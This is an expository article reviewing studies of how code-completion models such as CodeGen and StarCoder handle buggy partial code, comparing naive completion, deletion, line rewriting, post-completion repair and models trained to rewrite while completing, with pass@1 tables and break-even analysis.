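A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but not how the model responded to the bug, so Dinh and colleagues read CodeGen-2B's output on buggy-HumanEval, the benchmark with reversed operators. They looked at cases where the model succeeded after the reference prefix but failed after the buggy one, which excluded problems it couldn't solve even without the bug.

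### The same ending after either prefix

For each item, Dinh and colleagues compared the most common sampled completion after the reference prefix with the most common one after the buggy prefix. The two were the same in 90% of the items and in 93% of the problems with at least one failed item.

The two prefixes differ in one operator, and the change reverses what the program does at that point, so an ending that suits one prefix will rarely suit the other. If a model fails a case and wrote the same ending after both prefixes, it built on the bug as if the operator were still correct.

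The paper illustrates this with `has_close_elements` (HumanEval/0), where the buggy prefix has `if idx == idx2:` instead of `if idx != idx2:`, followed by the line that computes `distance`. CodeGen-2B usually continued both prefixes like this:

```python
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
```

These lines finish the correct program, but after the buggy prefix they leave a function that compares each number only with itself.

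The most common completion is a coarse summary of 100 samples. Suppose the same completion is the most common after both prefixes, but accounts for 40 samples after the reference prefix and 15 after the buggy one. The comparison would count this as no reaction, although the model's output has changed a great deal. The exact percentage is also uncertain because Dinh and colleagues' NeurIPS slides put the share of failures to react at 60% without stating what it is a share of. The paper's figures are the better guide because they are defined.

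Dinh and colleagues suggest that the model is insensitive to small changes in code, or that it defaults to patterns common in its training data. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and a memorised HumanEval solution would produce the same result. But the reversed operator does affect the model's probabilities. Most reference code had lower perplexity than the buggy version, meaning the models gave its tokens a higher probability on average. A reversed operator can therefore make code less probable without changing the model's most common completion.

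A planted bug is a small change to the input that should affect the model's completion but often doesn't. Research on adversarial examples looks for the more familiar opposite problem, in which a small change affects the answer when it shouldn't.

Results from a function-naming task give some support to the idea that models are insensitive to such changes. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (2024), models suggested names for functions before and after an edit. When the edit changed what a correct program did, the suggested name changed in only 30% of cases. It also changed in about 16% of cases when the edit left the program's behaviour alone, so the change in meaning added only about 14 percentage points. Missing the edit matters less here than in code completion, though, because a name describes what a function is for, and the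 old name may still suit a function with a reversed comparison.

### Moving the completion to the correct prefix

Dinh and colleagues also ran a swap experiment, which uses all the completions rather than only the most common one. They had the model continue the buggy prefix, then replaced that prefix with the reference prefix and tested the combined code. If the bug did not affect the completions, they should pass about as often as those the model generates from the reference prefix.

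The table gives pass@1 for both CodeGen models in the experiment.

| Benchmark and model | Buggy prefix, its own completions | Reference prefix, completions written after the buggy prefix | Reference prefix, its own completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-350M | 0.7% | 31.6% | 43.0% |
| Buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B | 3.1% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| Buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-350M | 2.4% | 2.5% | 27.6% |
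| Buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-2B | 4.3% | 4.6% | 37.8% |

On buggy-HumanEval, restoring the one altered operator in CodeGen-2B's completed programs raises its score from 3.1% to 40.8%, about three-quarters of its score when the given code is correct. The model was still writing most of the endings that would have worked after correct code, but the bug made them fail. This is strong evidence that the model continued the buggy code without working around the bug.

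The remaining gap of 14.1 points shows that the bug had some effect. Part of it could come from successful workarounds, because an ending that compensates for a reversed operator will usually fail once the operator is restored. But only 3.1% of the completions passed after the buggy prefix, so workarounds can account for at most 3.1 points. The other 11 points are a real loss, because the bug made the model less likely to write an ending that suits the correct code without making it more likely to write one that suits the faulty code.

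The results on buggy-FixEval, where the prefixes are the first halves of programs submitted to contests, conflict with Dinh and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to react to the change in the prefix. CodeGen-2B's score rises by only 0.3 points when its completions of the rejected half are attached to the accepted half, and stays 33 points below normal. If the model had not reacted to the difference between the two halves, it would have scored close to its normal 37.8%. Something in the rejected half must have changed what the model wrote, or made its completions incompatible with the accepted half.

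The paper does not explain this difference between the benchmarks, but one possible interpretation is that the swapped completions do not match the code before them. If a programmer renamed a variable while correcting the program, a completion that uses the old name will crash when it follows the corrected half. The two halves may also end at different points in the program, so the swapped completion repeats or omits a line. Either problem would lower the score even if the bug had not affected the completion.

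Mismatches would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, since the swapped score is only about 12% of normal. The two halves differ by fewer than 20 characters. Dinh and colleagues chose that limit after inspecting a sample of 100 pairs, in which most differences below it were focused changes in meaning rather than rewrites. The human mistakes therefore probably also influenced the completions themselves. A wrong condition or a misread input can lead a model to finish the program differently, with code that suits neither half. Chen and colleagues' finding that Codex wrote worse code after subtly buggy prompts is consistent with this.

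The case studies compared the most common completions only on buggy-HumanEval, so the 90% figure describes reversed operators. There is no equivalent figure for human mistakes.

On buggy-HumanEval, much of the code after the bug was usable and only the operator needed to change. This complicates a common account of how errors spread. *ROCODE* (2024) presents a method that checks code as a model writes it and backtracks when it finds an error. The paper assumes, but does not measure, that because a model writes one piece of text after another, it will build on any error it makes, and the later code will be almost redundant. This assumption may describe buggy-FixEval fairly well.

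### When the model does change course

CodeGen-2B sometimes found a way around the reversed comparison in `has_close_elements`. The prefix is the same as before, and the completion begins at `continue`, which tells Python to skip the rest of the current pass through the loop:

```python
            if idx == idx2:
                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
                continue
            else:
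                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
```

The faulty condition now selects the pairs to skip. When both positions are the same, the program computes a useless distance of zero and moves on. For every other pair, it computes the distance again and compares it with the threshold. For [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5, no pair is close enough, so the function correctly returns False.

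The finished program is slightly clumsy because it repeats a line, but it needed no change to the earlier code. Dinh and colleagues describe it as one of two successful completions among the 100 they sampled for this prefix, so the model could write the workaround but very rarely did.

A changed completion can still be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the function is `below_zero`, which should return True if a bank balance ever becomes negative. The running total is correct this time, but the prefix ends with `if balance >= 0:` instead of `if balance < 0:`. After the reference prefix, CodeGen-2B wrote the usual two lines, `return True` and `return False`. After the buggy prefix it wrote something longer:

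```python
        balance += op
        if balance >= 0:
            return True
        else:
            balance -= op
            if balance <= -1:
                return False
    return True
```

The extra branch suggests that the reversed comparison affected the model's output, but the function now returns True for every list. A deposit at the start triggers the first `return True`. A withdrawal at the start makes the balance negative, but the `else` branch immediately sets it back to zero, so the check for −1 never succeeds. The function then returns True at the first deposit or, if there is none, after the last operation.

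A short workaround was available:

```python
        if balance >= 0:
            continue
        return True
    return False
```

Like the successful completion of `has_close_elements`, this one uses the reversed condition to identify the harmless cases and skip them. Dinh and colleagues suspect that models struggle with such endings because the patterns are rare in high-quality code. A programmer writing from scratch would have little reason to put `continue` under a condition and the main logic after it when they could just reverse the comparison.

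The 2023 paper does not report how many workarounds there were overall, or how often each of the two kinds it mentions occurred: ignoring the faulty state and writing correct code anyway, and adapting the code to the bug. The pass rate after a buggy prefix roughly measures successful workarounds, because naive completion leaves the faulty lines in every program. By this measure, CodeGen-2B worked around the bug about 3% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 4% on buggy-FixEval, including any faulty programs that the tests missed. Failed attempts are harder to count because a changed ending is not necessarily an attempt to compensate for the bug. The most common completion changed in 10% of failed items, and these include endings like the one for `below_zero`.

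### How much of the failure is forced

Some of these failures are unavoidable, because some prefixes have no correct ending and naive completion cannot change them. The number of unavoidable failures matters a good deal when interpreting the scores.

Dinh and colleagues inspected the buggy-FixEval pairs by hand and found 25 whose buggy prefix was bound to print a wrong answer on some input, however it was completed, for instance because a print statement stood under a wrong condition. They kept these pairs, which make up about 9% of the 292 items. The share of unrecoverable prefixes could be higher, since a prefix can also be certain to crash or never stop. But 9% is far below the half that would have to be unrecoverable to explain why CodeGen-2B did worse with the buggy code than with no partial code.

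The swap experiment is further evidence against forced failure as the main cause on this benchmark. It attached the completions to reference prefixes, which all have at least one correct ending, and CodeGen-2B's still passed only 4.6% of the time. Some of those completions may have gone wrong because the rejected half left no good option.

The selection of pairs also made the benchmark harder. Dinh and colleagues removed 141 pairs, almost a third of those that otherwise qualified, because the rejected half contained no conditions, loops or output, so a model could ignore it and write the program afterwards. Removing them makes sense for a test of how models handle faulty code, but programmers also ask for completions at that early stage, when the mistake may be in a line that only sets up a variable. Scores on buggy-FixEval therefore probably understate how often a model would succeed across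 all buggy drafts, including early ones.

Wang and colleagues sampled 100 completions of each prefix from CodeGen-16B and measured pass@100, the share of prefixes for which at least one completion passed, averaged by problem. Pass@100 was lower after buggy prefixes than after clean ones on buggy-HumanEval, buggy-FixEval and a third benchmark they built themselves. They treat a prefix with no success in 100 attempts as not recoverable, or at least very difficult to complete by adding code, and conclude that a model will need to rewrite the partial code to some extent.

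A model can fail 100 times on a prefix that still has a correct completion. If its chance of success is 1% per attempt, it will fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 3%, that falls to about 5%. A run of 100 failures is therefore good evidence that the model's success rate is below about 3%, which may be all that matters to someone using that model, but it doesn't show that a correct completion is impossible. The workaround in `has_close_elements` came from a prefix with two successes in 100 samples. If the true rate was 2%, a fresh set of 100 samples would contain no success about 13% of the time, and the prefix would look unrecoverable despite having a known solution.

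The attempts also all come from one model, so they share its tendencies. A model that strongly favors the usual ending may write it dozens of times with small variations. In 2023, Dinh and colleagues saw only small gains when they moved from pass@1 to pass@10 and pass@100 for naive completion, and larger gains when they removed the partial code. They attribute this to the partial code constraining the output. It could do so by ruling out every correct ending or by making one wrong ending very likely.

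The two papers report different scores for CodeGen-16B, so it would be unwise to subtract a score in one from a score in the other. Wang and colleagues report a naive pass@1 of 17.5% on buggy-HumanEval and 16.4% on buggy-FixEval, against 4.4% and 8.0% in the 2023 paper, and do not explain the difference. The scores for CodeGen-2B are identical in both papers. The finding that pass@100 is lower after buggy prefixes doesn't depend on which set of scores is right, because it comes from a comparison within the 2024 paper.

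A stricter method would be to prove that no valid ending exists, but this is difficult even for errors that a compiler can detect. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a tool that checks Rust programs as a model writes them. In 961 faulty files, the tool typically reported the error three lines after the location that the Rust compiler gave for the complete file. Reporting it at that location is often impossible because the code up to that point may still have a valid completion. For example, a line may refer to something that the program could define later. The bugs in buggy-HumanEval and buggy-FixEval are harder to judge because the programs are valid Python, so a proof would have to show that no ending gives the right answers.

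### Where the bug is and where the prefix stops

One can work out by hand whether a single example has a correct ending. Reversing `!=` in `has_close_elements` produces four items that differ only in where the prefix stops.

| Last line of the prefix | What a correct ending has to do |
|---|---|
| `if idx == idx2:` | Put `continue` under the condition, then write the rest of the loop as usual |
| `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` | Add `continue`, then compute the distance again for the other pairs |
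| `if distance < threshold:` | Put a harmless `pass` under the check, then measure the other pairs in a separate branch |
| `return True` | No ending inside the function works, because it already returns True at the first number |

When the bug is a faulty condition on the last line of the prefix, the model can work around it by choosing what code the condition controls, because no later code depends on it yet. This workaround becomes more awkward as the prefix extends further past the bug, and eventually becomes impossible.

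Dinh and colleagues grouped CodeGen-2B's scores on buggy-HumanEval by the position of the bug and the position of the cut, each as a fraction of the reference solution's length. With reference prefixes, scores rose as the partial code got longer, as expected when less of the program remains to be written. With buggy prefixes, scores were poor overall but relatively good when the bug was on or near the last line of the partial code.

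Recoverability is one likely reason. Another may be that a longer prefix makes a model less likely to depart from the reference ending, as Dinh and colleagues suspect. In the first row of the table, the model still has to write most of the loop and could do something different at several points. By the third row, the code already looks like the standard solution with only `return True` and `return False` missing. The most natural completion is to add those lines, which produces the wrong program.

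The grouped scores cannot show how much each reason contributes, because a longer stretch of code after the bug affects both. They also average over items rather than problems, so a long solution with many operators, such as the 29-line grade converter that supplies 180 items, can dominate some groups. A cleaner test would keep only prefixes with a known workaround and vary the distance from the bug to the end of the prefix. If scores still fell as the distance grew, the cause could not be that the bug had become impossible to work around.

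## Deleting or repairing the partial code without retraining

Naive completion leaves the faulty code in place, so Dinh and colleagues also tried three methods that discard or change it, all using existing models without further training.

### Three procedures

The no-code baseline works by deleting the partial code. On buggy-FixEval, Dinh and colleagues kept the problem statement and the lines that read the program's input. Deletion doesn't require guessing where the bug is, but it discards everything useful in the partial code.

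In repair afterwards (completion-then-rewriting in the paper), the model completes the buggy prefix as usual, then a separate repair model called RealiT processes the finished program. The repair comes last because repair models normally learn from complete programs. Richter (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, designed RealiT to fix bugs by replacing a single token. RealiT estimates a probability for each pair of a location and a replacement, and for changing nothing, then searches for the most probable choice that makes sense.

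One successful repair involves `string_xor`, a function that compares two strings of binary digits and should write 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The buggy prefix ends with the first `return`, and the model added the `else` branch:

```python
    def xor(i, j):
        if i != j:
            return '0'
        else:
            return '1'
```

For "010" and "110", this gives "011" instead of "100". RealiT changed `!=` back to `==`, which fixed the program.

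Line rewriting (rewriting-then-completion) picks the line of the prefix most likely to contain the potential bug, hides it and has InCoder-6B write a replacement. InCoder can do this because its training included filling gaps using the code on both sides. The completion model then continues the altered prefix.

In `has_close_elements`, where the prefix ended with `if idx == idx2:`, InCoder wrote this line instead:

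```python
            if idx != idx2 and abs(elem - elem2) < threshold:
```

The new line restores the operator and does the distance check that takes two more lines in the original solution. The completion model only had to add `return True` and `return False`.

### Finding the suspicious line

Line rewriting requires locating a bug in code that is too incomplete to test. Dinh and colleagues looked for tokens to which a language model assigned low probability. This idea predates large language models. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reported that buggy code in ten Java projects tended to be less predictable to a statistical language model.

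For each token in the prefix, let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to that token after the code before it. Let p₂ be the probability of the model's favourite token at the same position. Then

token score = p₂ − p₁

A token scores 0 if it is already the one the model considers most likely. In `has_close_elements`, the model gives `==` a probability of 0.01 and `!=` a probability of 0.95, so `==` scores 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

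Subtracting the two probabilities helps where many tokens would be reasonable, such as at the name of a new variable. The name in the code might have a probability of only 0.01, but if the most likely name has 0.05, the score is 0.04, which is too low to suggest a bug.

A line's score is either the maximum or the average of its non-zero token scores. Suppose the faulty line's non-zero token scores are 0.94, 0.10 and 0.04, so the maximum is 0.94 and the average is 0.36. If another line has a single non-zero score of 0.50, using the maximum selects the faulty line, but using the average selects the other one. Dinh and colleagues used the maximum for their main results. The average did slightly better on buggy-FixEval, perhaps because a human mistake can spread over several tokens.

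The method found the right line about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval. On buggy-FixEval, the line counted as right is the first one that differs meaningfully between the rejected and accepted halves, which is not always where the bug is.

Dinh and colleagues also ran line rewriting with an oracle to measure how much choosing the wrong line hurts performance. The oracle compares the buggy prefix with the reference prefix and picks the first changed line. A real editor has no reference prefix, so it could not do this. The table gives pass@1 for two of the completion models.

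| How the line was chosen | Buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B | Buggy-HumanEval, InCoder-6B | Buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-2B | Buggy-FixEval, InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 29.6% | 28.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Maximum token score | 24.9% | 16.4% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Average token score | 23.0% | 16.9% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B scored 29.6% when an oracle chose the line with the reversed operator for InCoder to rewrite, compared with 54.9% when given the reference prefix. Perfect bug location would therefore recover about 5 of the 30 points between line rewriting and the reference score. Most of the remaining gap arises because InCoder's replacement line is wrong or hard to continue.

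On buggy-FixEval, the oracle did worse than the probability scores, and for CodeGen-2B it did worse than leaving the code alone (3.3% against 4.3%). Dinh and colleagues suggest that the first changed line may not contain the bug, or that several lines need to change. If so, the 53% accuracy figure is also unreliable, because it was calculated with that line as the correct answer.

Newer models also locate bugs less accurately in real projects than in short exercises. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested four models on the short exercises in HumanEval-Java and on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. All four did much worse on Defects4J, where the best pass@10 without a bug report was 5.83%.

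A model may fail to write the correct line even when its probabilities favor that line. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) compared buggy and corrected versions of single statements from Java projects. The least probable token in the corrected version consistently had a higher probability than the least probable token in the buggy version. But when the models wrote the code themselves, they reproduced the buggy version far more often than the corrected one.

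### Repair for reversed operators, deletion for human mistakes

The next table gives pass@1 after a buggy prefix for each remedy.

| Model | Buggy-HumanEval: deletion | Line rewriting | Repair afterwards | Buggy-FixEval: deletion | Line rewriting | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 4.7% | 14.1% | 22.5% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| CodeGen-2B | 9.3% | 24.9% | 23.6% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
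| CodeGen-16B | 20.2% | 24.3% | 24.1% | 17.6% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| InCoder-1B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| InCoder-6B | 6.9% | 16.4% | 25.2% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

All three remedies helped on buggy-HumanEval, where naive completion passed at most 4.4% of the time. Dinh and colleagues write that all three also helped on buggy-FixEval, but in their results, repairing the code after completion slightly lowered the scores of CodeGen-350M and CodeGen-16B, and line rewriting did not change the score of CodeGen-350M. They also write, in the caption of their results table, that line rewriting had the best average on buggy-FixEval, although deletion scored highest for every model.

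RealiT's training explains much of its success with reversed operators. Richter first trained it on correct Python functions and up to 100 altered copies of each, then on about 33,000 real bug fixes. Each alteration introduced a wrong variable, a wrong binary operator, a missing or extra negation, or a wrong constant from a short list. The bugs in Buggy-HumanEval are all changed operators, so they are very similar to bugs RealiT was trained on.

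The completions were also easy to fix. In the swap experiment, restoring the original operator in CodeGen-2B's finished programs raised the pass rate to 40.8%. A repair model that always made exactly this correction would score the same, but RealiT scored 23.6%. RealiT was probably the limiting factor, because its scores varied little across completion models (22.5% to 25.2%) while the reference scores ranged from 41.1% to 68.9%.

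RealiT is worse at fixing human mistakes than artificial ones, even when only a single token is wrong. Richter tested it on 2,028 real bugs from Python projects. It located 44% of them and both located and fixed 39%, compared with 76% and 67% for artificial bugs. RealiT also can't fix many contest mistakes because it can make only four kinds of change. For example, correcting the program that forms plurals requires replacing the variable `s` with the string `"s"`, which is not one of the four.

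A better repair model might not help much on buggy-FixEval. In the swap experiment, CodeGen-2B's completions passed only 4.6% of the time on this benchmark, almost the same as the 4.7% after repair with RealiT. Rewriting a line before the model writes its completion beat repairing the code afterwards for all five models, though only by 0.1 points for CodeGen-350M. However, this method changes only one line, and often the wrong one.

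Deletion avoids both problems, and it benefits most from a stronger model. On buggy-FixEval, its lead over line rewriting grows from 0.9 points with CodeGen-350M to 7.9 with CodeGen-16B. On buggy-HumanEval, it still trails line rewriting with CodeGen-16B, but by only about 4 points. A model that could solve nearly every problem from scratch would presumably score best by ignoring the draft. The programmer would lose their choice of names and approach, but the tests don't measure that loss.

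On buggy-HumanEval, repairing the program after completion worked better with longer prefixes, perhaps because the completion then stays closer to the reference solution and the finished program looks more like the code RealiT was trained on. Line rewriting worked better when the bug came later. Extra attempts also helped line rewriting more than repair after completion, probably because InCoder's varied replacement lines lead to more varied programs.

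### Damage to correct code

In an editor, it is not known in advance whether a draft contains a bug, so Dinh and colleagues also applied the remedies to reference prefixes, which did not need them. Any drop in this table is harm caused by the remedies.

| Problems and model | No remedy | Line rewriting | Repair afterwards | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen-350M | 43.0% | 35.9% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
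| HumanEval, CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 49.6% | 27.7% | 9.3% |
| FixEval, CodeGen-350M | 27.6% | 26.4% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| FixEval, CodeGen-2B | 37.8% | 37.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% |

When the prefix is correct, line rewriting lowers CodeGen-2B's HumanEval score by 5.3 points, and repairing the completed program with RealiT lowers it by 27.2. RealiT must have broken about half of the correct programs it received, or more if it also fixed some faulty ones. With CodeGen-350M, the score after repair is almost the same for correct prefixes (22.2%) and buggy ones (22.5%).

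In its original tests, RealiT also reported a bug in 29.5% of bug-free functions. Richter had trained it on equal amounts of correct and faulty code, which may make it too quick to report bugs when most code is correct. The search over combinations of location and replacement also increased false alarms. Without this search, the false-alarm rate was 23.0%, while the share of real bugs located fell only from 44.2% to 41.9%.

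Large language models have the same weakness. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked several models to fix programs without telling them whether there was a bug. The models damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired buggy ones, and often ended up adding and removing the same changes in a loop.

The wording of the request can make this worse. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models were more likely to assume correct code had a defect when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same bias and proposed running both the original code and the suggested fix before accepting the model's judgment. Repair after completion could use a similar check, because the program is complete and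 many docstrings contain examples to run. Line rewriting could not use one until the model had completed the prefix.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to limit the damage is to rewrite only when there is strong evidence of a bug. Line rewriting can do this by treating a token as a potential bug only if its score exceeds a threshold. Dinh and colleagues tried four thresholds with CodeGen-2B on buggy-FixEval.

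| Threshold | Reference prefix | Buggy prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.9 | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 4.3% |

With the threshold at 1, the method never rewrites code, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Every bug therefore stays, and the scores match those of naive completion. With the threshold at 0, both scores equal the no-code baseline, so the method apparently discards all the partial code.

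Between these extremes, a low threshold damages correct code and a high one misses bugs, but the trade-off is very uneven. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 recovers 22.4 points on correct code without lowering the score on buggy code. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 gains only 0.8 points on correct code and loses 2.9 on buggy code.

A token scores above 0.9 only if the model assigns more than 90% probability to the most likely token and less than 10% to the one present. The reversed operator in `has_close_elements` scores 0.94. The benchmark results at a threshold of 0.9 match those for line rewriting in the main buggy-FixEval comparison, so the method's small loss on correct code there depends on a high threshold.

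### How often a draft contains a bug

Whether a remedy helps overall depends on the share of drafts that contain a potential bug. Call this share b. If a remedy gains G points on buggy prefixes and loses L points on correct ones, it raises the average score when bG > (1 − b)L, or

b > L / (G + L)

For line rewriting with CodeGen-2B on HumanEval, G is 24.9 − 3.1 = 21.8 and L is 54.9 − 49.6 = 5.3. It therefore helps if more than about 20% of prefixes are buggy. The same calculation for the other results with CodeGen-2B gives these break-even shares:

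| Remedy | Reversed operators | Human mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Line rewriting | 20% | 22% |
| Repair afterwards | 57% | 98% |
| Deletion | 88% | 87% |

Deletion has the highest score on prefixes with human mistakes, but an editor that deleted every draft would do more harm than good unless nearly nine in ten drafts were buggy. The break-even share of 22% for line rewriting is very rough, because it is calculated from a loss of 0.8 points on bug-free drafts, which is less than one problem contributes to the benchmark score. If the true loss were 1.8 points, the break-even share would be 38%.

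A newer method, described in *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), can fill a gap in the code and correct nearby errors in one step. It prompts chat models to copy out the code around the gap and then write a replacement for that code. With errors planted within a few lines of the gap, and no extra training, DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the stored answer exactly in 24.5% of cases and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in 14.0%. The base versions of these models scored zero because they could only fill the gap and not change the code around it.

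But on the original benchmark, without planted errors, the base models did better than the chat models. DeepSeek's base model scored 61.9% and its chat model 56.1%, while Qwen's scored 57.1% and 44.4%. The break-even share is about 19% for DeepSeek and 48% for Qwen. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CodeGen-2B, because an exact match is a stricter standard than passing tests.

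In published code, the share of buggy programs is far below any of these values. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. They argue that this imbalance helps explain why detectors had over 90% accuracy on artificial test sets, but fewer than 10% of their alarms on real repositories were correct. Given 2,000 correct programs and one buggy one, RealiT's error rates would produce about 590 false alarms, and it would locate the bug less than half the time.

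Dinh and colleagues point out that drafts probably contain more bugs than published code because nobody has finished or reviewed them. They cite a figure of 70 bugs per 1,000 lines written, from a software company's 2015 blog post. If bugs fell on lines independently at that rate, about 25% of four-line prefixes and 44% of eight-line prefixes would contain at least one. Line rewriting would then be worthwhile, but repair afterwards would not. However, the figure covers bugs created during development, some of which programmers notice and correct within seconds. The relevant number for an editor is how many bugs remain when someone requests a completion.

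## B-MBPP and training models to rewrite as they complete

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained models on unfinished programs that contain potential bugs, which none of the remedies so far had done. In their approach, called joint rewriting and completion, the models read the description and the user's partial code, then write the whole program from its first line, making corrections as they go.

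The partial code is then only a hint. The tests run what the model wrote, so the buggy prefix no longer has to be recoverable. Given `below_zero` with the minus sign, a trained version of CodeGen-2B returned the usual correct function, restoring `+=` and keeping the user's names for the function and its argument.

### Seven ways to plant a bug

Wang and colleagues looked at successful and failed submissions from 1,000 CodeNet users to find common mistakes. They then wrote seven automatic changes that imitate those mistakes in correct programs. The examples below are theirs.

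| Change | Correct code | Altered code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `enumerate(numbers)` | `enumerate(number)` | The program crashes because `number` does not exist |
| Remove a keyword | `print(i)`, then `break` | `print(i)` | The loop carries on and prints more answers |
| Change a number | `if m < 59:` | `if m < 60:` | A clock can reach 60 minutes past the hour |
| Turn `while` into `if` | `while True:` | `if True:` | A search for prime Fibonacci numbers stops after one step |
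| Remove a condition | `if a % i == 0 and b % i == 0:` | `if a % i == 0:` | A search for common divisors accepts numbers that divide only `a` |
| Remove a branch | `elif arr[mid] > arr[high]:` and the line below it | Nothing | A search for the smallest element never looks in the upper half |
| Change an operator | `abs(elem - elem2)` | `abs(elem + elem2)` | The program adds two numbers instead of measuring the distance between them |

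Unlike the reversals in buggy-HumanEval, the operator change also covers operators such as `and`, `in` and `is`, and it can replace an operator with any other of the same type, not only its opposite.

Removing code doesn't always leave a bug to fix, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If removing `break` leaves a prefix that ends right after `print(i)`, the remaining code is correct but stops one line early, and a model can supply the `break` itself. This still counts as a potential bug because the stored ending no longer works.

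Other changes may be harmless no matter where the prefix stops. Dinh and colleagues kept a reversed operator only if the altered program failed a test, but Wang and colleagues describe no such check. For example, the clock program counts the minutes until the time reads the same in both directions, as 10:01 does. Its loop runs up to 999 times, but the longest possible wait is 250 minutes, so changing 999 to 998 would make no difference.

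### The new test sets and the training data

Wang and colleagues held back 100 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and used their solutions to build two benchmarks. b-MBPP has 976 items, 650 with one potential bug and 326 that are correct prefixes. b2-MBPP has 500 items with two potential bugs each. The team cut each altered program at a random point after the bug, whereas buggy-HumanEval has an item for every possible cut.

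The published b-MBPP scores almost certainly cover only the 650 buggy items. CodeGen-2B passed 4.9% of the time with naive completion, and its score would have been much higher if a third of the prefixes had been correct.

Wang and colleagues trained on the other 875 MBPP problems and 3,000 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests collection, with one accepted solution for each contest problem. The training set has 100,000 examples, 53,636 with a potential bug and 46,364 without. The correct prefixes are the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a solution, included to stop the model from damaging drafts that need no repair. Four prefixes from each of 3,875 solutions would give only 15,500 correct examples, and they do not explain where the others came from.

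### Training in two phases

Each training example consists of a description h, a prefix s and the full correct program, written t̂. The target is always the full program, even when s is already correct. Training adjusts the model to maximize

Pr(t̂ | h, s) = ∏ᵢ p(t̂ᵢ | h, s, t̂₁, …, t̂ᵢ₋₁)

Here t̂ᵢ is the i-th token of the correct program. The product is the probability that the model writes exactly that program, token by token, given the description and the user's draft. A model that copied a faulty operator from the draft would give the correct operator a low probability, which training penalizes.

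The result is the one-pass model. It has one chance to notice the bug, so Wang and colleagues also trained an iterative model that revises its own output:

t⁽ʲ⁾ = M(h, truncₛ(t⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)), with t⁽⁰⁾ = s and j = 1, 2, 3

M is the model and t⁽ʲ⁾ is the program it writes in round j. The function truncₛ cuts a program to the number of lines in the user's draft. For example, the buggy prefix of `below_zero` has five lines, from the function header to `if balance < 0:`. In the first round, the model writes a whole function. In the second, it receives only the first five lines of that function and writes the rest again. If the first round restored the plus sign but got the ending wrong, the second round starts from a correct prefix. The model gets no test results between rounds. It always does three rounds, so it writes three programs for each suggestion.

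To prepare the model for this, Wang and colleagues ran the one-pass model on its own training examples, truncated the outputs and paired them with the correct programs. They used three outputs from each buggy example and one from each correct example, which gave them 207,272 new examples for a second phase of training. By their count, about 20% of the outputs that began with a buggy prefix ended up in the correct group, presumably because the one-pass model had already repaired them.

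### A large gain over naive completion, a small one over deletion

The table gives pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval. StarCoder is an openly released code model with 15.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Naive completion | Deletion | Line rewriting | Repair afterwards | One-pass | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 3.1% | 9.3% | 24.9% | 23.6% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| InCoder-6B | 1.0% | 6.9% | 16.4% | 25.2% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
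| CodeGen-16B | 17.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| StarCoder | 18.2% | 35.4% | 26.4% | 25.2% | 36.1% | 37.8% |

Iterative training more than doubled StarCoder's score compared with naive completion, from 18.2% to 37.8%. But StarCoder scored 35.4% without this training when the partial code was deleted first. The one-pass model beat that by 0.7 points and the iterative model by 2.4, a small gain for 300,000 training examples. The smaller models gained much more over deletion, 11.1 points for CodeGen-2B and 19.9 for InCoder-6B, because they were poor at writing programs from scratch.

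Wang and colleagues write that their models "consistently outperform the other baseline models", and their iterative model scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was CodeGen-2B on buggy-HumanEval, where it scored 20.4%, below two older methods, line rewriting (24.9%) and repair after completion (23.6%). Both older methods relied on an additional model: the larger InCoder-6B for line rewriting, and RealiT, which specializes in such bugs, for repair.

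On the other three benchmarks, the smallest and the strongest model scored as follows.

| Benchmark and model | Naive completion | Deletion | One-pass | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-2B | 4.3% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Buggy-FixEval, StarCoder | 17.1% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 31.8% |
| b-MBPP, CodeGen-2B | 4.9% | 6.7% | 17.4% | 19.3% |
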